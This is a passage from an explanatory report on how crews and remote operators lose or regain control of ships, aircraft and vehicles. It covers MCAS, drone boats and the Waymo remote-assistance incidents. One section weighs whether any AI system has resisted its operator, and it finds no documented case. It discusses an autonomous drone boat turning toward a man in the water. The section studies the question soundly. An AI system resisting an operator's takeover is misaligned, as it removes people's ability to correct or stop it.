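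The Navy's own findings support much of this. The Navy reported that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console after a steering failure. Soule notes that the qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer between stations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, built a model of the console and found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust in backup mode, and did not mention the button for linking the throttles. It is a little unfair to the sailors to call this a lack of procedural compliance, because their procedures left out steps.

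The captain used backup manual mode because he had come to distrust the navigation system, according to a ProPublica article carried by gCaptain. The system had indicated more than 60 "major steering faults" that month, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. He thought backup manual mode was safer, but it removed the requirement that two people complete a transfer of control. He pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018.

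The New Zealand inquiry focused more on human error. When the interim findings came out, the Chief of Navy attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors" (New Zealand Defence Force, *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, 2024). The final report listed three direct causes: the heading towards land, the crew's loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and their mistaken diagnosis and failure to follow the thruster card. It also found twelve contributory factors, including training, supervision, haste and weak risk management, but the design of the bridge controls was not among them.

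This omission is hard to justify under the Court's own definition of a direct cause as any action, event or condition without which the accident would not have happened. If moving the thruster controls had switched off the autopilot, as a firm pull on the wheel switches off lane keeping in a car, the ship would have turned at 18:14:47. The design was therefore as much a condition of the accident as the officer's lapse. There may have been a good reason for this design, such as the risk of accidental knocks, but the control panel could at least have displayed a warning when the ordered and actual angles disagreed. A warning after ten seconds would have left the officer about three minutes.

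Defenders of the human-error explanation can point out that the same people had used the same controls successfully, and it seems odd to blame the equipment when an operator gets something right many times and then wrong once. *Manawanui*'s crew had switched between autopilot and hand steering for earlier turns that evening. International Business Times' *High-Tech Navy Ship Crashed And Sank* quotes a comment that "muscle memory" should have led the person in control to lean over and check the panel.

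People who do the same thing many times a day will occasionally forget to do it. If officers forget to switch off the autopilot once in 1,000 turns, it will happen about every 20 days on a survey ship that makes 50 turns a day (these figures are invented). Usually somebody notices within seconds and no harm follows. Design and procedures largely determine how quickly they notice.

Inadequate training is a strong but incomplete explanation for the *Manawanui* grounding. Neither the commanding officer nor the supervisor held a "platform endorsement", the navy's certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems. The officer of the watch held one, but the Court decided that he was not eligible for it because he had not completed the required courses. Yet one officer who reached the bridge with the commanding officer had completed the thruster course and held a valid endorsement,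 and another endorsed officer later took over the thruster controls. The autopilot stayed on for about ten minutes after both men had been called. By then their task was harder because the officer of the watch had shut down the engines and the ship was pounding on the reef. Still, so many people missed that the autopilot was on that better training alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

In its statement of probable cause for *Royal Majesty*, the NTSB combined the two explanations. It named the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. This approach seems the most useful because each item suggests something that somebody could change, whereas removing a captain leaves the next one with the same console.

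### Remedies, and whether they work

Professional Mariner reports that in August 2019 the US Navy announced it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020. A sailor can push a pair of physical throttles with one hand, and anyone nearby can see if one is further forward than the other. Physical throttles would probably have prevented the mismatch between *McCain*'s propellers.

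It is less clear that physical throttles would have prevented the first error, the transfer of steering to the wrong station. *Manawanui*'s crew had physical thruster controls, and moving them only strengthened the belief that the thrusters had failed. A physical control shows what the machinery is doing only if it is connected, or if a motor moves it to match what the autopilot is doing. A lamp on the control, lit only when the control is in command, would be a cheaper alternative.

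WorkBoat reports that the NTSB also recommended that the destroyers steer in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. This would restore the two-person transfer, a safeguard that The Maritime Executive says backup manual mode lacks. The helmsman knew he was supposed to keep the steering, so he would have had a chance to refuse the transfer. But the recommendation depends on fixing the faults that made the captain avoid those modes, because some crews will keep using the backup if they do not trust the normal mode.

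New Zealand's remedies were mainly organisational. The Court recommended minimum qualifications for every position on board, fixed requirements for keeping skills current, and a check that staff are qualified for their posts. It had already asked the navy to check that officers in key positions across the fleet held platform endorsements. These measures should help officers recognise the mode sooner, but they do not change the controls.

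There is little evidence that the remedies work. The best direct evidence concerns emergency procedures and comes from two incidents in Naval Safety Command's collection of lessons on steering failures. In one, a ship lost steering on the bridge while taking on supplies at sea, close alongside another ship. Within a minute of the bridge discovering the loss, the chief engineer had made contact, found that it was a control error and shifted the steering back. *McCain*'s crew took about three minutes to regain control. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers two crews and the first may have had an unusually alert engineer.

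In the other incident, the helmsman saw abnormal readings on the compass displays and thought his ship was turning towards the supply ship. He corrected with up to 20 degrees of left rudder, which swung the stern rapidly towards the other vessel. The captain declared a loss of steering, and the ship made an emergency breakaway. The crew had responded to a steering failure when the actual problem was a discrepancy in the compass readings.

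Even well-trained crews will sometimes misdiagnose a problem, and a good emergency procedure should allow for this. *Manawanui*'s thruster card and *McCain*'s override button both did, because the first step restored manual control whether the cause was a fault or a forgotten mode. Designers could put the mode check at the top of every checklist for unresponsive controls. This would delay the response by a second or two if the machinery had failed. Crews would have to practise the check until they did it before discussing the cause, since on both ships the right first step existed and nobody took it in time.

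## When control cannot be taken back

The officer on *Manawanui* could have regained control at any moment by switching off the autopilot. In a **lockout**, the person who should have control knows they need it but cannot get it in time.

Most lockouts eventually end because somebody finds the fault or pulls out a plug. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how long that takes and how much time is left before a collision. A ship in open water may drift for hours without harm, while a fast ferry in a river may have less than two minutes before it hits something.

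A lockout can start with a fault, a design that gives the system priority over the person, or outside interference. Most of the machines described below contained no AI.

### Eight and a half hours without steering

At 23:45 on 23 July 2025, the 44.6-metre cargo ship *Matthew Flinders III* was heading to Flinders Island, off Tasmania, when both rudders swung hard to port and stayed there. An ordinary autopilot, with no AI, was steering. In *Steering failure involving Matthew Flinders III* (2026), the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, attributed the failure to a few loose screws.

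The autopilot, like the steering on the *Northsea Rational*, moves the rudders until a sensor's reading matches the angle ordered. The screws held a linkage arm on the sensor's shaft. When the arm slipped, the reading froze. If the autopilot ordered 3 degrees to port while the reading was stuck at zero, the rudders would turn past 3 degrees until they hit their stops, because the reading would never match the order.

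The master put the engines in neutral and asked the engineer for emergency steering. The ship had several safeguards:

- **Hand steering from the bridge** used the same sensor as the autopilot, so it failed too.
- **A spare electric pump** could replace the main hydraulic pump. The engineer started it and nothing changed, because the pressure had never failed. The rudders were still receiving the wrong command.
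- **Three toggle switches on the bridge** bypassed the sensor, like the non-follow-up buttons on the *Northsea Rational*. They worked throughout, but only after someone had turned a selector switch in the engine room.

The engineer remembered turning the selector and telling the bridge. The master did not remember hearing this, and never tried the toggles. (One line of the findings lists this "non-follow-up" system as having failed, but the rest of the report makes clear that it was the ordinary hand steering.)

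Until the engineer turned the selector, the master was locked out in the strict sense, since no control on the bridge could steer with the rudders. After that, he had three working switches, but they had no labels and he did not know what they were for. This second stage is closer to mode confusion, because a clear explanation from the engine room could have ended it.

The master had about 40 years' experience at sea and six months with the company. He, the operations manager and the company's director all understood "emergency steering" to mean the spare pump, and the written procedure did not distinguish the pump from the toggles. Australian rules required a steering drill every three months. In the last one, nine months earlier and before the master joined, his predecessor walked the crew round the moored ship and explained its emergency systems. PortNews describes another ATSB investigation,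 involving the shipping company CMA CGM, in which the written procedures used only the term "steering gear failure", not the more common "emergency steering" and "local steering".

Seventy-one minutes after the alarm, the crew disconnected the steering gear and centred the rudders with a chain hoist. They could then steer roughly by running the two propellers at different speeds. At about 08:15, while the engineer was checking the sensor, the master saw the angle on the autopilot display change, and they found the screws.

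The angle indicators on the bridge used a separate sensor, which correctly showed the rudders hard to port. An alarm that compared the two sensors could have identified the fault within seconds.

Nobody was hurt, largely because the ship was about four nautical miles from the nearest island. Two and a half hours earlier, the master had been steering by hand through the narrow channel out of Bridport, using controls that depended on the same sensor. If the screws had slipped there, the ship could have hit the bank before anyone reached the engine room.

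International rules require ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to have a way of changing steering modes at the helm. The *Matthew Flinders III* was exempt because it measured 298. The company has since improved its training and posted a changeover procedure on the bridge and in the engine room. The ATSB accepted the training but not the procedure, and formally recommended a better one.

### Unplugging the autopilot

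The captain of the American shrimp boat *Sage Catherine Lane* was locked out for a much shorter time. On 7 June 2021, while heading into St. Augustine, Florida, he pressed the standby button on an ordinary autopilot so he could steer by hand. The autopilot did not release the helm, so he unplugged it.

The standby button, the intended safeguard, failed because it was part of the faulty equipment, whereas unplugging the equipment cut the power whatever the fault was. NTSB's *Grounding and Sinking of Fishing Vessel Sage Catherine Lane* (2022) records that the captain then found the rudder post pressing against the autopilot's angle sensor, which was loose and off by 4 to 5 degrees. He straightened a bent lever and secured the sensor with plastic zip ties, and he and the boat's manager decided that they didn't need a technician.

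Two days later the boat was leaving a river on autopilot, close to a stone jetty, when it turned sharply to port and hit the jetty. The crew escaped, but the boat broke up and sank. The NTSB thought the sensor might have come loose again, but it could not examine the autopilot, which had been lost.

During the second failure, the captain was below in his room, talking on his phone. The board named the empty wheelhouse as the probable cause and concluded that he could have taken over in time if he had been at the controls, so this was not a lockout. The first failure, though, had already given him a reason to distrust the autopilot near a jetty.

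In a similar case in 2018, the landing craft *Lauren Hansen* ran aground off northern Australia after an unexpected turn to port, according to The Maritime Executive's *Autopilot Malfunction Led to Grounding* (2018). The crew had kept sailing with a known fault in the autopilot, again an ordinary one, which had been applying port rudder by mistake since the ship left Darwin. Hand steering had worked then. When the ship turned towards land the next morning, the chief mate reduced power and rang the master, got no answer, and left the bridge to fetch him.

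### Less than two minutes on the East River

The ferry *Commodore* was travelling at nearly 38 knots through New York on 5 June 2021, with 114 people aboard, when the screen that processed commands for its port hull went blank. NTSB's *Grounding of Passenger Ferry Commodore* (2022) traces the failure to ordinary control software that didn't use AI. The software had produced about 200,000 error messages in five days, writing to a memory card so often that the card failed.

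When the system detected a control failure, it froze the water jets in their last position, which was full ahead. The captain pulled both levers back to slow down. Only the starboard jets slowed, so the ferry turned right, towards Brooklyn. He ordered full reverse, which cut the speed but tightened the turn. He tried a joystick, then ran to another control station, where the port jets still did not respond. The ferry hit old pilings at 8.8 knots, less than two minutes after the first alarm. One person had a minor injury.

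The captain had a backup control system and an emergency stop for each engine beside his chair. The backup had its own power supply, and he could activate it by pressing just two buttons. He used neither safeguard. He later believed that he had tried the backup, but the video showed that he hadn't.

His training records listed the backup, but nobody had made him show he could use it. The crew held monthly drills for lost steering or propulsion but never switched to the backup during them. The captain had used it only to clear debris from a water jet, and thought its four small joysticks were impractical for controlling the engines.

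Freezing the last command makes some sense for a momentary glitch, because a ferry that stopped every time would endanger the traffic behind it. But when each hull has separate jets, freezing one side makes the ferry swerve when the captain tries to slow down. The company's new procedure allows one attempt to reconnect, then requires the captain to use the backup, and then the emergency stops. This limits the time a captain can spend on diagnosis, which had taken up nearly all of the two minutes.

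### The Navy's drone boats

In 2025, the US Navy tested drone boats that ran autonomy software. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one of them out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The Navy blamed "an inadvertent command" in a statement reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

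According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), the drone's engine was in neutral and a safety lock was meant to keep its autonomy mode off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly released the lock with a remote message, and the autonomy mode came on, with a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object. The drone was still tied to the towboat, which may explain why it sped up, slowed down and crossed from side to side in front of the towboat.

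The captain had no way to control the drone from his own boat. After he fell into the water, the drone turned and sped towards him, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between them. The incident lasted three minutes.

The lock failed as a safeguard because one mistaken message could release it, and the person in danger had no switch of his own. The Navy's programme later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

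Releasing a lock should permit the autonomy mode, not start it, so something else probably went wrong as well. An unnamed source told Reuters that software failures and human error both contributed, including a communication breakdown between the boat's own systems and third-party autonomy software. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries the Reuters article, reports that the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. L3Harris says the operator who made the mistake did not work for the company.

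The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* describes the other accident, which happened a few weeks later. One drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a test, and a second hit its side and rode over its deck while Navy operators were trying to diagnose the software. The operators had lost the use of the first boat, but it is not public whether anyone tried to stop the second. The collision may therefore have involved a lockout, a failure to detect an obstacle, or both.

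### When the design gives the system priority

Aviation provides the clearest example of people struggling against software that repeatedly overrode them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and the other about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The crashes killed 346 people. An international panel later criticised both the software and its certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

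The software, known as MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was a fixed set of rules, not AI. It acted when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave a false high reading, the following cycle began:

1. The software moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
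2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to move it back, then let go.
3. Letting go reset the software.
4. Five seconds later the sensor still gave a high reading, so the software pushed the nose down again.

A press of any length was enough to reset it, according to the FAA. If the software moved the stabiliser by *m* each time and the pilot moved it back by *c*, then after *n* cycles it was out of place by

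*n* × (*m* − *c*)

Pilots could keep the error small by correcting it fully each time. If they used short presses instead, the error grew with every cycle while they were also dealing with false airspeed and altitude warnings.

Pulling back on the column did not stop the movement either. According to a regulators' review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), pulling back had stopped it on earlier Boeing aircraft, but the MAX's software overrode that safeguard. Pilots with years of experience on older models may therefore have relied on a response that no longer worked.

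The remaining safeguard was for pilots to recognise the problem quickly, switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, and move the stabiliser by hand. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that the software existed. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault and survived, apparently because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. Ethiopia's preliminary report on the second crash found that the crew switched off the motor but could not then move the stabiliser by hand.

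Boeing's redesigned 737 MAX software can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle. It cannot act again until the angle has returned to normal, so a pilot's correction stands. The software now switches itself off if its two sensors disagree, and Boeing has limited its total authority, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*.

Giving a system priority over human input can be reasonable. On the *Northsea Rational*, the requirement to match the tiller to the rudder protected against accidental knocks to the tiller, and UN Regulation 157 lets a car suppress steering that would cause an imminent collision. But these protections should account for repetition. A single sudden input may be a slip, but a person who keeps making the same correction almost certainly means it. In the original MAX design, repeated corrections had no more lasting effect than the first.

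### Interference from outside

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep Cherokee from miles away over its mobile internet connection. Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, had agreed to drive it. Miller and Valasek disabled the transmission on a motorway, and the car slowed however hard Greenberg pressed the accelerator. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Nobody was hurt. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

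The Jeep had no automated driving system. Its pedals were a familiar safeguard, but they relied partly on electronic messages that the researchers could disrupt.

A manufacturer may have remote access to a vehicle without hacking into it. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong inside a mine, where it was shielded from outside signals. Yutong could remotely update the bus's software, diagnose faults and access the battery and power supply controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it. The tests found no actual interference. The driver's controls would be little help if the bus lost power, so the main safeguard was the operator's ability to disconnect it from the mobile network.

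Many connected vehicles have similar links, whichever country they come from. The links have a safety purpose. Waymo, for example, used remote updates to correct the behaviour of its robotaxis. A bus company needs to know whether it can inspect, delay or refuse an update, and whether the bus will keep running if the company cuts the link.

False satellite positions are a different kind of interference. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts suspected someone had tampered with its navigation signals. In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during a period of widespread interference. The United Arab Emirates attributed that collision to a navigational misjudgement, so the collision is weak evidence of what false positions can cause. Ships in the Gulf faced false positions again in 2026, after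 war broke out there.

A crew with a false position is usually deceived rather than locked out, because the rudder and engines still respond. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were in a similar situation after their antenna cable came loose. Radar, depth soundings and landmarks can reveal the error, but only if someone compares them with the satellite position. On a crewless ship, the operator ashore might see the same false position and order a turn towards the rocks. Taking control would not help her unless the ship also sent her radar or camera images.

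### Defences

Separating a vehicle's networks keeps equipment with an internet connection, such as the radio, away from the steering and brakes. This would have made the Jeep demonstration much harder. But complete separation is rarely practical, because manufacturers want to update the software in the brakes as well as the radio, and a remotely operated ship has to accept steering commands from outside. Engineers can instead put a gateway between the networks that passes only a short list of permitted messages, though the gateway itself must also be secure.

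Authenticated commands carry cryptographic proof of who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. This lets a vehicle reject a stranger's commands, but it would still accept a mistaken command from an authorized person, such as the operator on the dock in California, or a harmful update from its own manufacturer. Requiring a second person to confirm dangerous commands would help prevent mistakes. So would checking commands against the vehicle's situation, so that a boat under tow could not enter autonomy mode, whoever ordered it. Civil satellite navigation is harder to protect because most of its signals have traditionally carried no such cryptographic proof, and ships cannot simply ignore them.

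Local manual control is a plug, valve or lever that works without the network or the software. Its great advantage is that the person using it does not need to know the cause of the failure. The captain of the *Sage Catherine Lane* regained the helm before he found the bent lever, and the crew of the *Matthew Flinders III* centred the rudders seven hours before they found the loose screws.

A physical cutoff needs a person close enough to use it. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to do so, and climbing onto a drone boat at speed would be extremely dangerous. For such vessels, the closest substitute is probably a simple stop command on a separate radio link, with a receiver that can cut the engine without going through the autonomy software. Anyone nearby, including a towboat captain, would need a transmitter. Stopping the engine is also risky, because a drifting ship can still hit something.

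### How common is each cause?

No public count of lockouts exists. Investigators generally classify them as steering failure, loss of propulsion or software error, and a captain who fixes one by pulling out a plug has little reason to report it. The lockout on the *Sage Catherine Lane* is on record mainly because the boat hit a jetty two days later.

In the accident reports, the most common causes are ordinary faults that don't involve sophisticated technology. The tanker *Bow Singapore* ran aground near Melbourne in 2016 after its rudder stuck at 5 degrees to port, according to *Poor maintenance led to steering failure and grounding of the Bow Singapore*, a summary by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS. The *Matthew Flinders III* and the *Commodore* both had a working backup, but in each case the person in charge had not practised with it. A shipping company could probably prevent more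 harm by making every captain steer with the backup a few times a year than by buying a more reliable autopilot.

Lockouts that happen because the system has priority over the operator seem to be rarer, but they can be much deadlier because every copy of the product has the same flaw. Unlike a loose screw on one ship, the 737 MAX's repeated nose-down command was built into the whole fleet.

Outsiders often interfere with satellite navigation, but this mostly deceives crews rather than taking control from them. The Jeep and bus cases showed what was possible under test conditions. There appears to be no publicly documented crash in which an attacker remotely took over the steering of a car or merchant ship in ordinary service. This is somewhat reassuring, but past frequency is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker with access to a manufacturer's update system could disable thousands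 of vehicles at once, whereas faults tend to occur one at a time.

### Has an AI system resisted its operator?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system in a vehicle or ship resisting its operator, in the sense of detecting that a person is trying to take control and acting to prevent it. A system that fails to respond, or continues with its last instruction, is not resisting in this sense.

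The 737 MAX comes closest in effect, because its software repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. But this took only a false sensor reading and a five-second delay. The software would have behaved the same way whatever the pilots had been trying to do.

The drone boat of June 2025 is the most relevant case, because it was running autonomy software and turned towards the captain while he was in the water. The known facts point to a mistaken command and a rule about keeping its distance. Nobody had a working control for the drone to override. But the turn towards the captain remains unexplained, and the only public evidence is a short official statement, a book and anonymous sources. A full investigation report with the boat's command log would be much stronger evidence.

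The absence of cases in which software resisted an operator is only modest evidence about future systems. Few crewless ships are in service, and the software in most of the accidents above was too simple to represent an operator's intentions. To detect resistance in a more capable system, an accident investigator would need a record of what the person ordered, what the software received and why it responded as it did. Investigators could not even examine the autopilot on the *Sage Catherine Lane*.

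## Remote operators

If a robotaxi cannot get past a fallen tree and nobody aboard can drive it, a remote operator may help, possibly from several states away. The operator may only advise the software (remote assistance) or may drive the car (remote driving).

### Advice or control

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the vehicle does next | The software, taking the advice into account | The remote person |
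| Who steers and brakes | The software | The remote person, through the link |
| What the remote person has to see | Enough to answer a question | The road, continuously and with little delay |
| If the link fails | The software drives on or finds a place to stop | Nobody is driving until the software takes over or stops the vehicle |

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has ruled out remote driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's remote staff can only send information or advice, and that a lorry that gets no answer should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. The design also means there are no remote steering or brake controls for an intruder to take over, though he might still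 try to send false advice.

The two roles are harder to separate when the advice is very specific. Someone who draws a path around an obstacle has largely chosen what the car will do, even if the software steers. How much she controls depends on how often the software rejects her suggestions, and no company has published that figure.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi reaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The company's letter to Markey fills in some of the steps.

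1. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It stays in control of the car and keeps using what the sensors detect.
2. The question goes to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live pictures from the outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected. She can rewind the pictures to see what happened a moment earlier.
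4. She answers the question. In harder cases she can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The software checks her answer against the current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. She returns to the pool of agents, and her next request may come from a different car.

Remote agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. The software usually resolves the question itself before the agent replies. In one Waymo video, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into that route. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so.

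Waymo's agents respond to requests from the software instead of monitoring the cars, so they largely avoid the vigilance problem that affects a supervisor behind the wheel. But they also will not notice a mistake unless the software sends a request. When a Waymo drove into a closed motorway lane because its software had misjudged the situation, remote staff therefore had no particular reason to be looking.

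If the link fails, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

### Driving from a desk

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, is the only one of the seven companies to have told Markey that its remote staff may drive a car. They usually do less, such as giving advice, changing the destination, restarting a system or nudging the car a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla says in its letter that they can take direct control only if everything else has failed and the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The software has to grant them access, and it caps their speed at 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to travel to it.

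Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a live lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, the company had never used the tool outside training.

Low speed limits make sense because of *latency*, the time that information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person.

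For example, if video takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and her command takes just as long to reach the car, the car travels 1.1 m during each delay at 10 mph, and 6.9 m at 100 km/h. If she also takes one second to react, the car travels a total of 6.7 m at 10 mph before it begins to brake, or about 42 m at 100 km/h.

A lost link is also easier to deal with at 10 mph, because a car braking moderately at 3 m/s² can stop in a little over 3 m. Tesla's software checks the connection quality before accepting commands, but the company did not tell Markey how long its delays are or what the car does if the link drops while someone is driving it remotely.

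### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey published the companies' letters and his findings on 31 March 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, also draws on later correspondence, which is the source of several of the delays in this table.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
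| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Philippine for staff there | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst |

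Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Roughly half of these agents are in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States handles more complicated work, such as responding to a collision or dealing with the police.

Markey objects to the overseas staff for three reasons: distance adds delay, the agents have not passed an American driving test, and foreign laws may apply to the data they handle. The concern about licences has some merit, because agents may have to interpret unusual American road signs. Waymo trains its overseas agents in local road rules, but Markey's office considers this no substitute for an American licence.

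The concern about delay is weaker. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues to suggest that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous threshold for remote *assistance*. Using an agent in the Philippines adds 100 milliseconds each way, which would make a five-second answer 4% slower. The agent's thinking time matters much more, because the road can change while she studies the picture.

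Working conditions differ between companies at least as much as delays do. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, days or nights, with breaks. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, and staff must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. None of the companies gave evidence of how shift length affects the number of wrong answers.

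All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its software, and May Mobility that the companies' figures are not comparable. These objections have some merit, because a Waymo may request help even when its software could proceed confidently, so a cautious company could look worse than a reckless one. But the companies also did not answer when Markey asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, a figure that would have avoided much of this problem. Motional did disclose that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The mix of its requests has therefore changed, but it is unclear whether the total has fallen.

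Waymo's published figures put only a loose upper limit on how often its cars ask remote agents for help. If each request takes an agent 20 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents working without a pause could handle about 2.1 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the agents could answer one request every 1.9 miles. The real rate is probably much lower, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is one request in 5 miles or one in 500.

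### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the stationary Waymo and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. By then, six vehicles had passed the bus illegally,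 five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car, which moved off only after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after similar incidents with school buses. Such an update cannot correct an agent's mistake unless it also changes how the car responds to the agent's answer.

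Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture, but neither explanation looks likely. The agent was working in Michigan, and the Philippine licences that worried Markey belong to Waymo's overseas staff. The bus was standing still with its stop arms out both when the question arrived and when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, but the agent might have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question or answered too quickly.

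The incident also exposes a gap in the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. To reject advice, a vehicle needs an independent way to check it. If an agent proposes a path that crosses a cyclist's, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the software needs an agent to determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little to check the answer against. The software's ability to reject advice therefore protects people better against collisions than against misunderstandings about what the law requires.

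One remedy would be for the car to refuse to move on a single "No" and ask a second agent, who would not see the first answer. A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the car by a few seconds. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a blurred picture could mislead both.

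### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymos stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they sent a request for a person to confirm this first. According to a Waymo statement in the Cyprus Mail, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but "the outage created a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

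Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

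Suppose 70 remote agents each need 20 seconds to answer a car's request. Together they can answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After 10 minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes for an answer. If new requests then fall to 100 a minute, the agents still need about eight minutes to clear the backlog.

Only the number of agents comes from Waymo, which gave it two months after the power cut. The real queue may have been worse, since not every agent is certified for every type of request. The calculation still shows how suddenly a system can become overwhelmed. These agents could just about keep up with 200 requests a minute, but a fleet of 3,000 cars would produce 300 if one car in ten sent a request every minute.

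Companies can run a small pool of agents because cars normally need help at different times. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. An earthquake would do the same and also damage roads and perhaps the mobile network. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

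Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early operations and no longer suited a fleet of its size. It began sending cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is cheaper than keeping hundreds of spare agents, and one accurate report of a power cut can save every car in the area from sending the same request. But each car now crosses with less human checking, and an error in the information could affect many cars at once, while an agent's mistake affects one.

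### Rules for remote staff

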